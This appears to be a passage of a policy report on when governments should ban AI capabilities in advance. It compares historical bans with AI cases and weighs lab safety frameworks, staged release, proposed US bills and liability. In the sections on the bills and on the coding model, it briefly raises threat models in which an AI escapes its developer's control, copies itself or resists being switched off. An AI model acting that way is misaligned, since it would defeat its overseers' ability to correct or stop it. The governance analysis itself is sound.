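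Irreversibility explains the recombinant DNA pause well. Scientists feared organisms that would multiply beyond control, and they resumed work once they had ways to keep those organisms in the laboratory or make them die outside it. The rules loosened as loss of control came to seem less likely.

The permanence of the harm explains much less about the ban on blinding lasers. Killing a soldier is more permanent than blinding one, yet the laws of war allow it. Many people saw deliberate blinding as especially cruel, and governments could easily give it up. The delegates who agreed to the ban at the Vienna conference also discussed landmines, which kill people and permanently maim others. Armies already owned huge numbers of landmines, and the delegates could not agree on what to do about them until 1996, when they settled for tighter restrictions. A separate treaty banned anti-personnel mines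 the following year, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. The evidence of harm was far stronger for landmines than for lasers, so what governments would lose by giving up the weapon probably mattered more than the permanence of the injury.

The AI Act's bans also do not depend closely on whether a harm can be reversed. The Act bans employers from using AI to judge workers' emotions, even though an employer can often correct a decision based on a wrong judgment. Companies can sell AI systems that help control a water supply or power grid if they include safeguards, although a fault could kill people. Some bans do guard against lasting losses. A copied database of faces can expose people for life because they cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password. But the official justification is that the banned practices "by their inherent nature violate fundamental rights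 and EU values". This justification is closer to Sunstein's idea of a loss that money cannot measure than to the economists' concern with lost flexibility.

Commercial and political interests seem to have influenced what lawmakers banned. They regulated job screening and credit assessment, which are large markets, instead of banning them. Police forces wanted live face recognition and got exceptions to the ban. These interests cannot be the whole explanation, since lawmakers could have banned many other unprofitable practices and did not. They seem to have needed a moral objection as well, such as disgust at governments scoring their citizens.

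Having little to give up is not necessarily a bad reason for a ban. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that the delegates in Vienna could ban blinding lasers partly because no army depended on them yet. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the same treaty in 2014 and had still not agreed on a ban by the end of 2025, while the technology was becoming more useful to their armies.

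## Deciding in advance which capabilities to ban

A regulator deciding whether to ban a capability in advance usually has little evidence about it, but can get some guidance from earlier cases. The table compares eleven of them. The entries are rough judgements, and those for Kimi K3 and GPT-4o concern harms that nobody has measured well.

| Case | Use that withdrawal could end | Could anyone repair the harm? | Substitutes | Could a safe trial reveal the harm? | Cost of a ban |
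|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | All, within hours | Not once attackers had learned of a flaw | Several for the known jailbreak | Mostly | High |
| Kimi K3's open weights | Only use through cooperative hosts | Depends on the misuse | Similar models within months | Partly | High |
| GPT-4o | All | Unclear | Many, but poor ones for attached users | Slowly | Moderate |
| Claude in the US military | All, in about seven months | Disruption yes, mistaken strikes no | Rival models | Partly | High |
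| Grok's undressing of real people | All on xAI's servers | No | Nudifier sites | No need, the harm was obvious | Very low |
| Vioxx | All sales | Only with money | Older painkillers | Yes, with a placebo group | Moderate |
| Original OxyContin | Nearly all | No | Heroin | Poorly | Low for pain patients |
| StarLink maize | Nearly all, over several years | Nobody established an injury | Other maize | Probably | Low |
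| CFCs | Nearly all new production | Slowly, over about eighty years | Few at first | No, the damage built up worldwide | High at first |
| Recombinant DNA | None, if organisms had spread | No | None while every laboratory paused | Yes, under containment | Low for a short pause |
| Blinding lasers | All, if armies comply | No | Other weapons | No need, the injury was known | Low |

The ability to stop a product is a poor guide to whether anyone can repair its harm. X could switch off Grok's image editing and Merck could stop selling Vioxx, but neither could undo the harm already done. By contrast, nobody could recall the CFCs already in the air, yet the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

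Substitutes can help or defeat a ban, depending on who uses them. Growers of StarLink maize could easily plant other varieties, but many people who had misused OxyContin turned to heroin. A regulator therefore needs to ask separately what legitimate and dangerous users would switch to. A lack of good substitutes doesn't rule out a ban, since companies developed many of the replacements for CFCs after governments had agreed to restrict them.

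Trials have worked best for harms that appear quickly in a body or a laboratory, and they work badly for harms that depend on years of use, enormous scale or a determined attacker.

The case for a ban is clearest when a product causes irreparable harm and people would lose little by giving it up, as with nudifiers and blinding lasers. CFCs were expensive to give up, but a ban was still justified because the damage was global and growing. Open weights such as K3's are the hardest case because nobody can withdraw them after release, but a ban would sacrifice large benefits and might delay attackers by only a few months.

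### Thresholds that laboratories set for themselves

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold the companies to account. Anthropic and OpenAI both use capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous enough.

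Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. At either threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights.

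This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but Anthropic presents it as an industry-wide recommendation and says it cannot promise to follow it alone. It argues that if only careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the company's own risk assessment is adequate. If their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic makes a firmer promise that, if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has the lead.

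The recommendation about theft matters for open weights because publishing a model's weights gives everyone the power a thief would have. If a thief could cause a catastrophe with the weights, a developer that followed the recommendation could not publish them, even if a hosted version with strong filters was acceptable.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical capability thresholds. The company will not deploy a model above the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and above the Critical threshold it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

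OpenAI soon had to apply the higher threshold. In August 2026 the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. It paused its largest planned training run and began rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

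OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a system in which a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The people who want to move a model forward must therefore show that it is safe enough, but OpenAI is still judging itself. OpenAI also says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but this would not stop a published copy.

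These decisions show that a company's own thresholds can hold back a valuable product, but not that the company would keep to them if a rival were about to overtake it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as this does not raise the overall level of risk. It is hard to see who could check that condition while companies are competing to release models first.

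### Releasing a model in stages

Anthropic judged its first Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, the company has instead given Mythos models to selected partners for defensive security work, so they can find and fix software flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in a similar way, with approval for one customer at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

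With a staged release, the developer or the government only has to decide whether each customer is trustworthy, rather than show that the model is safe for everybody.

Staged release works well for cybersecurity because partners can use the model to repair the software that it threatens. It works less well for biology, because defences take much longer to build. The way cooperative partners use a model also reveals little about what criminals would do with it. If the last stage is publishing the weights, success in the earlier stages is not enough to justify it, because everything the developer learned came from a model it could still monitor and switch off. Publishing the weights needs a separate decision, based on tests with the safeguards removed.

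### Review by the US government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Cameron reports that it also asks them to help choose "trusted partners" who would get the models early. The order sets up a clearinghouse for government, technology companies and operators of hospitals, power stations and other infrastructure to work together on software flaws that AI finds.

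The order is voluntary, so it does not formally require anyone to prove anything, and a developer can release a model that officials dislike. But in practice, officials can use export controls against companies that do not cooperate, as they did with Fable 5. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

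A secret standard is particularly unhelpful when the decision is irreversible, because a developer needs to know the requirements before it publishes the weights. A thirty-day review may be enough for a hosted model, since officials can keep learning about it after release. Open-weight models, which the programme apparently exempts, need a longer review.

### Letting the government block a model

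Dario Amodei has proposed a stronger system modelled on aviation safety. According to Fudan University's summary of his June 2026 essay, models above a certain threshold of computing power would undergo mandatory tests and outside audits, and the government could block or deter the release of those that pose unacceptable risks.

Anthropic (2026) filled in the details that month in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Anthropic chose these risks partly because the harm would be severe and "difficult to reverse". Under one option, an agency could act if a developer:

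- failed to complete and publish the required reports or outside evaluation;
- hired an evaluator who was unqualified or not independent enough;
- gave the evaluator too little time or access;
- deployed a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards, according to its own assessment or the outside one.

This is a sensible division of the burden of proof. The developer has to produce evidence about its model, and if it fails, the agency can seek a penalty or a ban on further releases without proving that the model is dangerous. Anthropic suggests preventing abuse by barring the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk and perhaps requiring it to go to court. A temporary order could take effect in an emergency, but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

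The framework does not set a separate standard for open weights, although the fourth condition partly makes up for this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how developers train, inspect and protect their models. That is a good reason to judge a hosted model together with its safeguards, but an evaluator should judge an open-weight model mainly by what it can do without them.

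The limits on which developers the framework covers are a more serious problem. It applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These limits spare small companies paperwork, but a small laboratory's weights are as difficult to recall as a large one's, and a specialised biology model may need far less computing than a general chatbot. Anthropic itself expects that the computing needed for a dangerous model may fall.

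### The leaked bill

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The order would have to come from a federal court in Washington, and only the Commerce Department could request it (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

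The government would bear the burden of proof. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the bill does not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. In terms of Page's threshold, the court would have to weigh the harm from a false alarm but not the harm from missing a real danger.

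Requiring an imminent risk also works poorly for open weights. A group might take two years to turn a published model into a weapon, so a judge could reasonably find that no attack was imminent on the day of release. But a court order could not work after that day. A better test would be whether the chance to prevent the harm is about to disappear, even if the harm is years away.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but he accepts that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compares this power to emergency orders for dangerous workplaces or chemicals. Mowshowitz replies that AI may cause irreversible mistakes,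 so the government should block first and argue later, under a formal procedure with a quick appeal to the courts.

Mowshowitz is right that the government should be able to act before a judgment, at least where waiting for one could mean losing control of the weights. Cimino's concern about abuse is also reasonable, given that a judge found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. The temporary orders in Anthropic's framework would address both points better than the leaked bill does, because the government could act at once but would soon have to justify an order or lift it.

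Cimino also says the bill would not replace export controls. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on any other department or official suspending a model, because the export order against Fable 5 in effect suspended that model. Anthropic has promised to revise the language on state laws and is open to changing the bill's risk thresholds, which come from California law. None of the AI hacking incidents that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 appears to have reached those thresholds.

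The main rival to Anthropic's draft in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would let the government stop risky models, but the FRONTIER Act requires standards or licences for outside evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Without such requirements, developers, who may pay the evaluators, could choose the most lenient.

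### Buytaert's two-part test

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, supports open weights but accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a release. In *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026), he proposes that the government should first have clear evidence both that releasing the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is and that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something similarly widespread, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse.

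Both parts are useful. The comparison with existing tools tests for marginal risk, and the requirement that blocking work would rule out a ban that merely sends people to a foreign website. Buytaert applies the test to hosted and open models alike, but he considers irreversibility the best argument for restricting open ones, because publication may be the last time anyone has meaningful control over them. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed his line, though he expected one to eventually.

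Buytaert's test demands too much evidence. If "clear evidence" means being 70% sure that a model is dangerous, Page's formula makes that the right threshold only when missing a real danger does less than half as much harm as blocking a safe model. That cannot be true of a mass-casualty weapon. Buytaert could answer that governments will exaggerate weak evidence, so the law should hold them to a high standard. That is a good reason to require evidence that a court can examine, but even a small chance of catastrophe can be well documented. A better version of his test would require clear evidence of a serious risk, without requiring that the harm be likely.

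His second condition could also stop every country from acting, because each can point to developers elsewhere, even though a joint ban would pass the test.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the most sweeping proposal. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

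Under the permanent ban, a developer could not get permission by proving that its system was safe. During the pause, developers would have to wait for the government to build the agency, and after the pause they would have to pass the agency's review. The bill makes no exception for hosted models. This fits its purpose, since the fear is that a superintelligent system could escape or resist being switched off, and hosting it would then give no real control.

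The definition is much weaker than the argument behind it. The summary covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Existing models arguably meet this already. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes systems that surpass human intelligence, which is a higher bar. A ban this severe needs a definition that engineers can test before they start training. The summary's other criterion, the ability to plan and carry out the overthrow of the government or the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to the feared harm but very difficult to test safely.

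### When a fixed rule is better than judgement

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow observed that precise rules cost more to write, while general standards cost more each time someone applies them. Rules therefore suit decisions that come up often. The most dangerous models are rarely released, so on this basis alone regulators should judge each release separately.

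Case-by-case judgement may take too long. A developer can publish weights in an afternoon, and Grok posted its images faster than anyone could review them. Such judgement then works only if the law already requires the company to wait for a decision, and that requirement is itself a fixed rule.

A rule can also help officials resist pressure they can foresee. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government would prefer to have no houses there, but once people have built them, it will want to protect them with dams. Builders who expect this will build anyway. Similarly, a company may hope that once millions of people depend on its chatbot, no regulator will dare to remove it. A rule that applies before launch gives the company less reason to create that dependence.

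Companies face the same problem with their own promises. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, as Sanders's office points out, but in its current policy it says it cannot promise to meet its full recommendations alone. But in November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to strengthen its protections, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its shares rose, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. That is encouraging, but investors may be much less patient with a year-long delay that loses customers to a competitor.

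The choice between a ban and case-by-case review also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose officials review 50 models a year, one of which would cause a catastrophe. They approve all 49 safe models, each of which brings society 1 unit of benefit, and catch the dangerous one 95% of the time. They will miss one about every 20 years, and over that time the safe models will bring 980 units of benefit. A total ban is therefore better than review only if one mistake does more than 980 units of harm. If the models are hosted and withdrawing them would prevent nine tenths of the damage, the threshold rises to 9,800 units of harm before withdrawal is taken into account. Irreversibility strengthens the case for a fixed rule because it makes reviewers' mistakes more harmful.

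A fixed rule can cover cases its drafters did not intend and miss others that they wanted to include. It works best when people can easily tell whether someone has broken it, as with a ban on AI agents sending payments that nobody can recover. "No dangerous models" is a poor rule because officials would have to judge what counts as dangerous every time they applied it.

### When liability is not enough

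The alternative to banning and mitigating is to let companies release what they like and make them pay for the harm. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists several conditions under which this fails, including when the harm is more than the company can pay for and when there is a good chance that nobody will successfully sue.

Suppose a company worth $2 billion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. A precaution costing $500 million would remove the danger. Society should want the precaution, because the expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only $20 million, and it will go ahead without the precaution.

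Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms, because an insurer would charge more for a dangerous release. But no insurer could cover the worst harms. Anthropic's higher biological threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.

Open weights also make lawsuits harder to win, because victims would have to show which of many copies and versions had helped the attacker. By contrast, liability is a good remedy when a hosted coding model deletes a customer's files, because the provider has records, the loss is limited, and a court can estimate it.

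The criminal penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill partly address this problem, because an executive can fear prison even when the company cannot pay. Threatening to dissolve a company after a catastrophe would add little deterrence, since lawsuits would probably have bankrupted it anyway. The threat is more useful if the government can dissolve the company as soon as it breaks the ban, before anyone is hurt.

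### A hosted coding model

A hosted model might write software very well and also find flaws that attackers could exploit. The provider can shut off all access within hours. Companies can restore damaged systems from backups, but they cannot make stolen data secret again. Open models will probably catch up within a year. Trusted partners can test the model on real software. A ban would deprive ordinary programmers and security teams of a valuable tool.

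Given these facts, a ban would be a mistake. The provider should release the model in stages, monitor it for misuse, and give customers time to prepare a fallback. A narrow ban could still be worthwhile, such as one on letting the model attack outside systems without a person's approval.

Several facts could change the verdict. The provider could not count on being able to withdraw the model if its security was so weak that a rival state could probably steal the weights, or if the model could copy itself elsewhere. If the model could shut down a country's power grid within minutes, withdrawal would be too slow, whoever held the weights. In any of these cases, the provider should keep the model out of public use until it has fixed the problem. A plan to publish the weights would also require a new assessment.

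### Open weights that could help make a biological weapon

If a developer published a model that reaches Anthropic's lower biological threshold even when users try to remove its safeguards, nobody could withdraw it or bring back the people killed in an attack, and liability would not cover the damage. Experts could test the model in a secure laboratory first, but they could not foresee every way that attackers might improve it over the following years.

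The drawbacks of a ban depend on what it forbids. Banning a model that has dangerous biological knowledge might slow down vaccine research. If the ban covered only publishing the model's weights, the developer could still host it and give approved biologists full access, or publish a version without the dangerous knowledge.

Suppose, for illustration, that banning publication of a model would cost society $1 billion a year and that an attack would cost $1 trillion. If no other developer would publish a similar model, the ban is worthwhile when publication would raise the annual chance of an attack by more than 0.1 percentage points. If there is an 80% chance that another developer would publish one, the ban prevents only a fifth of the added risk, so publication would have to raise the chance by more than 0.5 points. A ban may therefore be worthwhile even when a substitute is very likely,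 if the harm is large enough.

The verdict would be to ban publication, and to impose the ban before release, because only then can it work fully. The verdict would change if an equally capable model was already available for download everywhere. The government would then do better to focus on detecting outbreaks and making vaccines faster. It would also change if experiments showed that the hardest part of making a weapon was laboratory skill or obtaining materials, and that the model helped with neither. The ban would be unnecessary for models whose dangerous knowledge had been removed by a method that withstood both fine-tuning and information placed in the prompt.

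### Keeping a ban reversible

A ban also closes off options, and it can outlast the reasons for it. One remedy is an expiry date, or sunset clause, which ends a law unless the legislature renews it. A House draft from June 2026 put one on a rule barring states from regulating the development of AI models (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The rule would expire after three years, so states could act again if the federal rules proved too weak. Hashim criticises Anthropic's leaked bill as inflexible because it would override many state laws without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen it.

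Expiry dates do not guarantee a careful review. In 1994, Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because lawmakers did not renew it. But they repeatedly extended several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 that were due to expire in 2005.

If officials do nothing by the deadline, a restriction should lapse only when they could correct the lapse later. A restriction on a hosted model should end automatically, because the government can impose it again. The Fable 5 order would have been easier to defend with a 30-day limit. A ban on releasing dangerous open weights should continue until somebody lifts it, because a developer could publish the weights during even a short gap, and no later ban could recall them.

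A ban that continues by default could easily become permanent through neglect. To prevent this, the law could require the regulator to publish its evidence every year, and let developers with new test results demand a decision within a fixed time. Anthropic's framework recommends an annual review of which developers the rules cover, and an annual review of the banned capabilities would be at least as useful. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill ends when a working regulator has been created, so Congress could extend it indefinitely by refusing to fund the agency, without voting for an extension.

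Reviews also need new evidence. Biologists could relax the recombinant DNA rules because they had continued their research under containment. A ban on publishing a model should therefore let approved researchers study it securely, or the regulator will face the same uncertainty every year.

Finally, a ban is easier to reverse if the banned model still exists. The Sanders–Casar bill would have its new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying every copy removes the danger of theft or escape, but anyone who later wanted the model back would have to train it again. Destruction is probably still justified for a system that might resist control. If the danger comes only from publishing the model, storing the weights securely preserves the option to reverse the ban, provided that the security is good enough.
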